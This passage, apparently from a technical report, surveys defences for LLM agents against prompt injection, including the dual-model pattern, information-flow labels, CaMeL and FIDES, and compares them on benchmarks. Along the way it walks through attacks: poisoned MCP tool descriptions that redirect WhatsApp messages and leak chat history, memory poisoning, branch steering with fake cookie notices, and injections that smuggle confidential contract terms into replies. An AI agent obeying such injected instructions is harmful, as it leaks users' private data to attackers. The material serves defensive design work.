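The assistant also has no shell and no tool for browsing the web. The model is still as easy to fool as before, but these limits remove the 12 exfiltration routes counted earlier and the three destructive actions, provided that the developer has not overlooked a channel.

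A successful injection could still corrupt the summary. The assistant might leave out an urgent message, report a false account number or tell the user to call the attacker's phone number. None of this requires another tool call, so the policy engine cannot block it. The loss depends on what the user does with the false information. To reduce it, a company can require staff to call a number they already have to confirm new bank details.

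Several ordinary requests would now fail:

- "Tell Anna that Thursday is fine" needs permission to send.
- "Find the contract she mentions" needs access to the shared files.
- "Put the meeting in my calendar" needs permission to change the calendar.
- "What did the landlord write in March?" needs access to older mail that the user has already read.
- "Give me the link to the registration form" needs a web address in the answer.

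The developer can restore some of these by granting access for a single request. For the message to Anna, the harness could obtain a new access token for sending, and the policy engine could allow one message to the address the user picked from the contact list. The user would see the draft before it was sent. An injection might still add private information to the message, but only Anna would receive it.

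This protection fails if the attacker is the person the user wants to answer. Suppose a supplier sends the hostile email, and the user asks the assistant to check the contract and reply to the supplier's question about delivery dates. An injection could make the assistant include the contract's confidential price limits in the reply. The access token allows the assistant to read the contract and message the supplier because the task requires both, and the user chose the recipient. Only the user's review of the draft could prevent the leak.

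## Limiting what enters the context

In the supplier example, narrower permissions could not stop the leak because the task required access to the contract and the ability to reply. The injection could work because the same model read the hostile email, read the contract and wrote the reply. A developer can also change the design so that the model that chooses the actions never reads the hostile text.

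*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for doing this. They all follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers what the agent writes, because a link can leak data and a saved note can steer the agent later. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee security, so each pattern deliberately prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

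### Withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read

The simplest way to apply the principle is for the policy engine to withdraw dangerous tools as soon as untrusted content arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to establish what this achieves. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same policy engine but never obeys untrusted content. An agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak.

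An agent meets this standard if the policy engine permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This result holds whatever wording fools the model. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can learn nothing from message timing. It covers leaks but not deleted files.

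An agent has to lose the ability to send data before it reads a hostile email. If it reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses that ability, the injection can first make it send the secret. If it loses the ability after reading the email but before reading the secret, the injection can still have made it send any private data it already held.

The morning summary works as before under this rule, but an assistant can no longer answer an email after reading it. The user can restore this ability by approving the exact reply. Approving "the next message" is not enough. In one of Dongol's examples, the injected message uses up that approval, and the policy engine then blocks the real reply.

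### Choosing the actions before reading

Three of the six patterns have the model choose its actions while the context contains only the user's request.

In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, and the harness shows the result to the user without returning it to the model. A shop's chatbot might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and opening the password settings. An injection in the fetched data has no effect because the model never reads it. An injection in the user's request, perhaps in text pasted from a website, can only make the model pick a different action from the list. A mail assistant built this way could display unread messages but not summarise them, because the model would have to read them first.

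The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read tool results, but only after it has fixed the list of calls. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan contains one calendar search and one message to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second message, although it can change what the boss receives. The plan also has to fix as many details of each call as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

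In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program instead of a list. The program can contain loops and can pass untrusted text to other models that have no tools. Loops help with a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week", where the number of messages depends on the mailbox. As before, an injection cannot add steps but can alter the values the steps use. Sometimes the attacker does not need an injection. If the program picks collaborators by counting incoming mail, a stranger can qualify by sending fifty emails. Counting only people the user has written to would prevent this.

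### Giving the reading to a separate model

In the map-reduce pattern, isolated copies of a model each read one document and have no tools. Each copy returns a restricted answer, and a separate step combines the answers. If the task is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, for example, each copy reads one file and answers whether it is one of those invoices. Malicious instructions in a file can cause that file to be sent, as a convincing fake invoice could, but they cannot cause any other file to be sent. This protection holds only if the final step attaches the files without a model reading them.

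Isolation would also help with the Gray Swan scenario in which a marketing email made an agent hide a message about a critical deadline. Suppose the office assistant sorts 12 messages into "urgent", "can wait" and "newsletter". If one model reads them all, a hostile email can influence all 12 labels, which have 3¹² = 531,441 possible combinations. Giving each message to a separate copy of the model limits the hostile email's influence to its own label, but then no copy can notice that two messages contradict each other.

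#### The dual-model pattern in the mail assistant

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more general version. A planning model has tools but never sees untrusted content, and a reading model sees untrusted content but has no tools. The harness passes references between them. For the morning summary, this works as follows:

1. The harness gives the user's request to the planning model, which requests the unread mail.
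2. The harness fetches the mail, stores it under the name $MAIL, and tells the planning model only that $MAIL exists.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $MAIL. The harness inserts the real text and sends it to the reading model.
4. The harness stores the reading model's answer as $SUMMARY, again without showing it to the planning model.
5. The planning model asks the harness to display $SUMMARY, and the harness shows the text to the user.

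The hostile passage reaches only the reading model, which cannot search files or send mail. The passage can still falsify the summary, and Willison adds that it could include text meant to persuade the user to copy scrambled private data into an attacker's website. He calls his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complex and the protection is lost if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the planning model.

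The pattern does not solve the supplier problem by itself. The planning model could give the reading model both the supplier's email and the contract, store its answer as $DRAFT, and send it. The tool and recipient would be correct, but the draft could still contain the confidential price limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection could hide such data in non-printing characters, which even a careful user might miss. Dongol proves that a dual-model agent can leak a secret through a corrupted answer if nothing tracks where the answer came from. CaMeL, a later design from Google DeepMind, addresses this flaw, as Willison acknowledges.

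A better plan never gives the supplier's email to a model that has read the contract. The user has said that the supplier is asking about delivery dates, so the planning model can have the reading model extract the date from the contract alone. The planning model then writes a sentence with a blank for the date, and the harness fills it in. The reply is less helpful, because it would not answer a further question in the email about partial deliveries.

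### Fixed choices and free text

If the planning model needs to know something about a message, the reading model should return a choice from a fixed list. The harness can check the answer against the list and reject anything else. It cannot check free text this way, because a sentence that looks like a summary may contain another injection. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) points out that conventional operating systems can reliably enforce rules on messages between programs because those messages have fixed types, which natural language lacks.

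A fixed list also limits how much data an answer can carry. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice of eight folders at most three. A paragraph of free text can carry a password or a complete set of instructions.

The web agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) normally accepts only true/false values, numbers within a stated range, dates, and options from a stated list. When a task needs another kind of answer, such as a contributor's full name, the user sees the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject it. In *SPA* (2026), each reading step also has a required format, and uses a model with no tools and no memory of the plan. A required format protects the planning model only if every field is narrow, because even one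 free-text field can contain an injection.

Even an answer restricted to a date or a yes/no can do harm. A date within a ten-year range has about 3,650 possible values, so a reading model given both the supplier's email and the contract could encode a price in the date. A false "yes" is dangerous if the program pays an invoice whenever the reading model reports that a manager has approved it, so the program should check the approval in the company's own records instead.

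### Removing text after use

The context-minimisation pattern removes text once the agent no longer needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into offering a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The customer's wording can affect which cars the query finds but not how the model presents the price. An injection in the database could still affect the answer.

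The researchers apply the same idea to a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor. Deleting the patient's original message is not enough, because the model may have copied an injection into its summary. A fixed form with no free-text fields prevents this, as long as the form can describe the symptoms.

For the office assistant, the harness can start a new context for each request, so that a newsletter summarized at nine o'clock cannot affect a reply written at ten. Dongol shows that an agent running in a loop is relatively secure if it starts a fresh session each time and withdraws its tools at each untrusted read. It can leak data if it regains the sending tool while an old email is still in its context. Starting fresh is less convenient for the user, because the assistant can't tell which message "the second one" refers to.

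### Filtering records by the user's permissions

Many agents search a large collection of records and add the best matches to the context. The harness should first remove every record that the user could not open directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent no more access than the user has, and less where possible.

In one example, a customer asks an assistant to book a table and list the allergies that previous customers have recorded. A model with those records in its context might reveal them despite instructions not to. If the harness searches with the customer's own permissions, the records never reach the model, so no prompt can extract them. Filtering works best as part of the search. If the harness picks the ten best matches and then removes nine that the customer isn't allowed to see, the model has only one record left.

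A hostile email in the user's own inbox still passes this filter, but the harness can sometimes remove the risky part of a record. For example, a booking assistant needs to know when the user is free, so the harness can give it the times of calendar events without their descriptions, which outsiders may have written.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The planning model also reads the description of every connected tool, and an outside company may have written that description. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning attacks" for attacks that exploit these descriptions. Later that month, Invariant Labs published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), in which its researchers connected the coding tool Cursor to a WhatsApp server and to a second MCP server they controlled.

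1. The second server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it.
2. The next time the server started, it replaced the tool's description with one containing instructions about WhatsApp messages. The user received no notice of the change.
3. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, it changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the chat history that was already in its context.

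The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so running its server in a sandbox would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen text.

In a second experiment, the researchers got the agent to leak the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message. This took more work, perhaps because models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. The researchers did not publish success rates for either attack. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a variant in which a poisoned tool description has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The description then makes the model send the whole conversation to the attacker.

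The planning model needs the tool descriptions to do its work, so separating it from the mail does not stop these attacks. The harness can store the approved version of each description and disable the tool if the text changes. It can also include only the tools the current task needs, so a fact-of-the-day tool would not be in the context when the agent sends a message. For important tools, the developer can write the descriptions instead of using the supplier's text.

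### Poisoned memory

Starting a new context does not help if the agent has already saved the injection to its long-term memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested this on six models with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. A false memory might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker controls only the document. The attack works if the agent saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it.

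The models differed most in what they saved. When managing their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Once such a memory was in the context for a related task, GPT-5.5 acted on it 79% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 60%. For unrelated tasks, these figures fell to 13% and 6%. Across all three steps, attacks on related tasks succeeded between 3.0% and 66.0% of the time, depending on the model.

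The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, this result shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often a new attack would succeed.

The design of an agent's memory also affects how often an injection succeeds. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one injection in a tool result and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, using five different memory systems. With injections refined for each system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 30% to 71% of runs, depending on the system. Graphiti, the system with the lowest rate, stored the injection every time but retrieved it for only 31% of later tasks. In another test, with more varied tasks and about 50 harmless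 conversations already in memory, the rates ranged from 0% to 45%, partly because the injection had to compete with more memories.

Saving a memory after reading untrusted content should count as a consequential action under the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The harness could block it or ask the user to approve the exact text. The assistant would then no longer automatically remember useful facts from emails, such as a colleague's new office. The rule also has to cover memory systems that run separately and save information after the conversation, since limits on the main model's tools do not affect them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

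### Delimiters and provenance labels

When the model has to read untrusted text, the harness can put delimiters around it and add a provenance label stating where the text came from. Labeling each message is more useful than using one label for the whole inbox, because it can distinguish the user's manager from a stranger. But even a protected label helps only to the extent that the model has learned to act on it, as *LLMON* (2026) notes and the role confusion experiments showed.

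Pulipaka and colleagues tested labels by putting tags around outside content and telling the model not to save memories from it. The table shows how often six models saved false memories meant to change how they talk to the user. The last column shows the rates after the attack was revised using the format of the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Tags and instruction | Tags and instruction, revised attack |
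|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

The same tags almost eliminated the attack on four models, but it stayed mostly effective on the other two. Markers also gave only partial protection in INFUSE. The low rates in the table are encouraging, but a stronger search for attacks might raise them, as one did when Nasr and colleagues attacked Spotlighting.

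Dongol's proof shows why labels alone cannot guarantee security. Marking text reversibly preserves all its content, so a model that would obey the original instruction might also obey the marked one. The agent is secure only if the model respects the marking. A label is more dependable when ordinary code checks it, for example to block a payment to an account number that came from an outside email.

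### When the document contains the instructions

All of these limits make an agent less useful when the user wants it to follow instructions in a document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a mail assistant rarely needs to do this, because untrusted messages should seldom determine which actions it takes. But people do ask for it, as with the emailed to-do list in the Progent study.

An agent that uses the dual-model pattern can copy such a list into the user's task manager, since the planning model does not need to read it. But to carry out the tasks, the planning model has to know what they are. The harness could show the list to the user and pass only the items they approve to the planning model, which makes those items the user's own instructions. This works for five short tasks from a colleague, but less well for a forty-step installation guide that the user does not understand.

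Coding agents often face this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a separate model that reads outside documentation and converts it into a strict list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. They call this the safest design they can consider, but the agent can no longer read the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Similarly, a database agent that cannot see its query results cannot tell whether they answer the user's question.

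Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. An agent following an unfamiliar installation guide usually works this way. If it has to read the guide and choose its own commands, the developer can run it in a sandbox without private data or access tokens and have someone inspect the result before using it elsewhere.

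## Enforcing rules on where data may flow

Sandboxing an agent or withdrawing a tool restricts the agent regardless of what data it is handling. Information-flow control refuses a tool call only when sending that data to that tool would break a rule. To check this, the harness labels each value with who may have influenced it and who may see it, and passes these labels on to anything derived from that value. Engineers used the technique before agents existed, for example in web browsers, to stop programs from sending out private data.

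### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label shows who may have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label shows who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a simple version with two settings for each label: trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. A more precise version uses sets of people. If a model reads x and y and writes something new, the result gets these labels:

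writers(result) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means the members that two sets have in common. Anyone who influenced either source may have influenced the result, and only people who could read both sources may read the result. The harness applies both rules to everything in the model's context because it cannot determine which parts shaped the answer.

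In the supplier example, suppose the user and Anna may read the contract, and the user and the supplier may read the supplier's email. If a model reads both and then writes a reply, the reply's readers are {user, Anna} ∩ {user, supplier} = {user}, and its writers include the supplier.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for checking a call:

- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or the values passed to it.
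- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The reply breaks both rules, so the harness blocks it or asks the user. This stops an injection from putting the contract's price limits in the reply. But the confidentiality rule alone would also block a reply containing only the delivery date, because the supplier isn't allowed to read the contract. A developer can relax that rule to allow this when nothing untrusted influenced the call, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. Under the relaxed rule, a plan that takes the date from the contract alone passes if only the company's staff can edit the contract, but a draft based on both documents still fails.

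The confidentiality rule can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that answers several emails in one session. It might put sales figures from one colleague's message into a reply to another who is not yet allowed to see them. The labels show that the second colleague was not allowed to read the first message, so the assistant cannot send the reply on its own.

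### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines labels with the dual-model pattern. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". The capabilities are tags on each value that record its source and who may read it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with requests much like this one: "Send Bob the file he asked for, to the address in his email." The planning model sees this request but not the email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

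```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name = ask_reader("Which file does Bob want?", email)
address = ask_reader("Which address does he give?", email)
file = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, then works through it:

1. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
2. It gives the email to a reading model without tools, which returns a file name and an address. The program can require the second answer to have the form of an email address. Both answers inherit the email's untrusted label.
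3. It fetches the file, which brings its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before sending anything, it checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient.

Suppose Bob's email quotes a newsletter containing an injection that makes the reading model return the attacker's address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from untrusted text, and it isn't on the user's list of trusted addresses, so the interpreter stops at the last line, before the file leaves the account, and can ask the user to approve the recipient. The dual-model pattern alone would have sent the file, because it keeps no record of where the address came from.

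The interpreter does not detect the attack, so it would stop in the same place if Bob had given a genuine new address. The user would then have to decide whether the address was really Bob's.

An injection could instead change the file name and leave Bob's usual address alone. The program would then fetch the wrong file, perhaps the supplier's contract. A rule on who may read each file blocks the message if Bob isn't allowed to see that one. If he is allowed, he receives the wrong document, but nobody gains access to anything new.

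The separation also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a small reading model on the user's own computer may be able to do it. The company that runs the planning model then never sees the user's mail.

### What the design guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that the program fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. CaMeL provides this however persuasive an injection is, because the model that writes the program never reads the injection. Data-flow security means that untrusted text cannot corrupt the values in those calls or the answers that decide between branches. Separating the models does not provide this, so CaMeL relies on its labels and policies to block dangerous values.

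Costa and colleagues prove a narrower property, called explicit secrecy, for a harness that tracks labels and checks each call. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of calls. Writing ≈ for "looks the same to the attacker", the property is:

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Once the sequence of calls is fixed, what the attacker can see does not depend on the secrets. This property does not cover what the attacker learns from the agent's choice of sequence.

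For example, a user might ask the assistant to send a supplier a reminder if the supplier's contract is worth more than £1 million. The reminder contains no secret, but its arrival reveals that the contract exceeds that amount. Twenty such yes-or-no choices could distinguish about a million possibilities. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid the agent from making any publicly visible call after reading a secret. Their model also leaves out side channels such as call timing and network packet size.

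These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the harness's settings and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description, like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, would reach the planning model directly.
- The labels are correct. If the harness marks a stranger's text as trusted, the rules treat it as the company's own.
- The policies forbid the actions that would do harm.
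- Every call goes through the check. A shell command that contacts the mail service directly with a stored access token would avoid it.

### FIDES and the AgentDojo results

According to a passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a later test of an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Under attack, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356. Because a competitor ran the test and the adaptation may have made CaMeL less useful, the 30% completion rate on ordinary tasks may not be CaMeL's best performance.

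Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program first. The harness shows the model trusted results but replaces each untrusted result with a variable name, so that the untrusted content does not make the whole context untrusted. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, have a separate model answer a question about its contents, or read the contents itself, which tightens the restrictions on later calls.

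FIDES can also record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an important action while still excluding free text. For example, if the user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email requests a meeting, the planning model needs only a "yes" or "no". A separate model can then format the details for the calendar tool without passing them to the planning model.

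Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the fixed answer types, which they considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The percentages are the shares of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the number of successful injections in a separate test.

| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
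| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most of the attacks, but only the rules prevented all of them. Averaged over the four types of work, FIDES with rules completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with rules and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, partly because o1 handled the variables better. FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

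Some of the failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the payment.

The zeros for FIDES with rules exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. The researchers removed them after checking them by hand. Across all the systems, the cases they removed included calls that the harness had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer. They had also labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from and may trust a field that an attacker can write to.

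### Using a computer without seeing the screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A tool for sending email has a clear purpose, but a click can accept a cookie notice or delete a file, depending on where it lands. The planning model cannot look at the screen to tell which, because the screen may contain an injection.

Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program with branches for everything it thought might happen. A separate vision model described the screen, and another quarantined model call checked the description against a prediction, such as whether a cookie notice was visible. The interpreter used the answer to choose a branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about four branches.

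The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Their main result was that it retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks without the protection. With Claude operating the screen, the system completed 62 of these in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on a single attempt.

The single-attempt figure is a better guide to everyday use. Counting the best of five assumes that something can identify the successful attempt, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed a file or submitted a form.

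The reported 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, also depends on repeated attempts. With up to three attempts, its score rose from 24.4% to 29.0%. With one attempt, the score would have been about 22%, calculated the same way. The scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default because it cannot check them automatically.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which completed 20 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 25 for CaMeL. Within five attempts, FIDES completed 40 and CaMeL completed 39. FIDES used 29.6 times as much text as the unprotected agent because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history. CaMeL used 1.88 times as much as the unprotected agent.

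#### Steering the agent down an existing branch

Both adaptations left out the rules on where data may flow, because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. An attacker cannot add a step to the program but can try to choose which of its branches runs. The researchers call this branch steering.

In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Programs for web tasks usually include a step for closing such notices, so the vision model returned the position of the fake button, and the click opened a site the attacker had chosen. Checking the page's underlying code blocked simple versions of the advertisement but not more elaborate ones. A second model assigned to check the screen could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also obstructing ordinary tasks. In a second attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels fooled the vision model,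 but its answer still passed the checks.

The program limits what such an attack can achieve. An attacker can easily exploit a generic step that closes notices, but to redirect a bank transfer, they would have to predict a more specific plan and falsify several answers in a coordinated way.

### False data inside a permitted call

An assistant with ordinary tools has the same weakness. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that if the policy allows untrusted text in a message, a hostile email can still corrupt a summary the user asked the assistant to send to a coworker.

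A stricter policy could require the message text itself to be trusted, but the assistant would then need approval to send any summary of a stranger's email. The stricter rule makes more sense for payments. It would stop an account number forged through agent data injection, because the number keeps the untrusted label of the email it came from, but it would also reject a correct number that a new supplier sent by email.

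### AgentDyn: when the task changes along the way

CaMeL and FIDES work best when the user's request already determines what to do. But the agent often has to discover the next step. A checkout page may require it to log in first, or a website may require a code sent by email.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require planning of this kind. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every instruction the agent encounters along the way. Costa and colleagues use a broader test, which counts any task where the right tool calls or answer depend on the data. 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks meet it.

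All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with the attackers' aims gives 560 attack cases. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

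| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter, which removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
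| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, so its perfect security score doesn't show how well it would protect a working agent. Progent also did much worse than it had on AgentDojo, where it had little effect on ordinary work. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning the right permissions among many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro but still completed only 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence. Meta-SecAlign remained useful and let relatively few attacks succeed, but those attacks were fixed, and adaptive attacks have beaten it in other tests.

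Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed programs, but missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a separate study of defences, did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each set of tasks. Li and colleagues also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so CaMeL and Progent could not seek approval when a rule blocked a call. Three of the researchers had helped to develop DRIFT and PIGuard, which gives them an interest in the comparison, although neither defence did well enough to suggest that the test favoured it. The comparison did not include FIDES.

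The result shows that a high score on AgentDojo does not carry over to changing tasks, but it overstates the problem for a typical user, whose tasks will not all need a new plan. It also does not rule out improvements to CaMeL. In the computer-use tests, CaMeL completed four of 60 tasks on the first attempt with a generic prompt, but 25 with the prompt and checking tool that Foerster and colleagues designed. The planning model can write a branch for a login page without reading the page, because login pages are predictable, but it cannot predict the commands in an unfamiliar installation guide.

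### The work of labels and policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read each value, and what each tool may do with it. Debenedetti and colleagues name this as an important limitation of CaMeL, whose users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

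To add a server to Microsoft's experimental MCP gateway, a developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on the annotations that MCP tools can carry. For example, the harness could always allow a tool marked as read-only and limited to known sources, and ask about any tool marked as destructive. The shortcut relies on the annotations being accurate.

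Labels also become more restrictive as a session goes on. Once the main model has read an untrusted message, everything it writes is treated as untrusted until the harness removes that message. A later reply may then need approval even if it has nothing to do with the message. Hiding untrusted text in variables delays this, and starting a new context resets the labels.

Broad labels can also mark untrusted content as trusted. GitHub's MCP server labels content from private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable if only employees can write there. But an employee may paste a customer's bug report into a private issue, and an injection in the report would then carry the trusted label.

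### Deployment in late 2026

A 2026 SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. It also says that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists. This still appears to be true of CaMeL, but Microsoft and GitHub have begun to release simpler forms of information-flow control.

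GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results if the user enables this. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has an experimental setting that combines these labels and checks them before certain calls. In the 2025 GitHub demonstration, the hostile issue would have been labeled untrusted and the private repositories labeled private, so a rule against publishing from a context containing both would have blocked the leak. An agent working only on public or only on private repositories could continue without interruption. The setting does not yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other MCP server.

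Microsoft has also added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) describes it as experimental and optional. By default, the toolkit hides untrusted results from the main model and uses a second model, which has no tools, to read them. However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the toolkit treats it as trusted and public, which removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether this default should be stricter.

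GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically on repositories, use a simpler filter. According to GitHub, the software assigns issues, comments and proposed changes a trust level, based on the author's relationship to the project and whether the content has been merged into the main branch. It removes anything below the chosen level before it reaches the model. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the example of an agent that sorts new issues only from trusted contributors. This filter would have kept a stranger's issue away from an agent like Cline's, but that agent was meant to answer issues from anyone.

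Chrome's browser agent draws on CaMeL but does not provide its guarantee. A separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which Google says was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model pattern, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. But the main planning model still reads the page, and the check relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed rule.

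Researchers are also extending CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. With each agent protected separately, they completed considerably fewer ordinary tasks, and protecting the exchanges between them generally reduced the number a little further.
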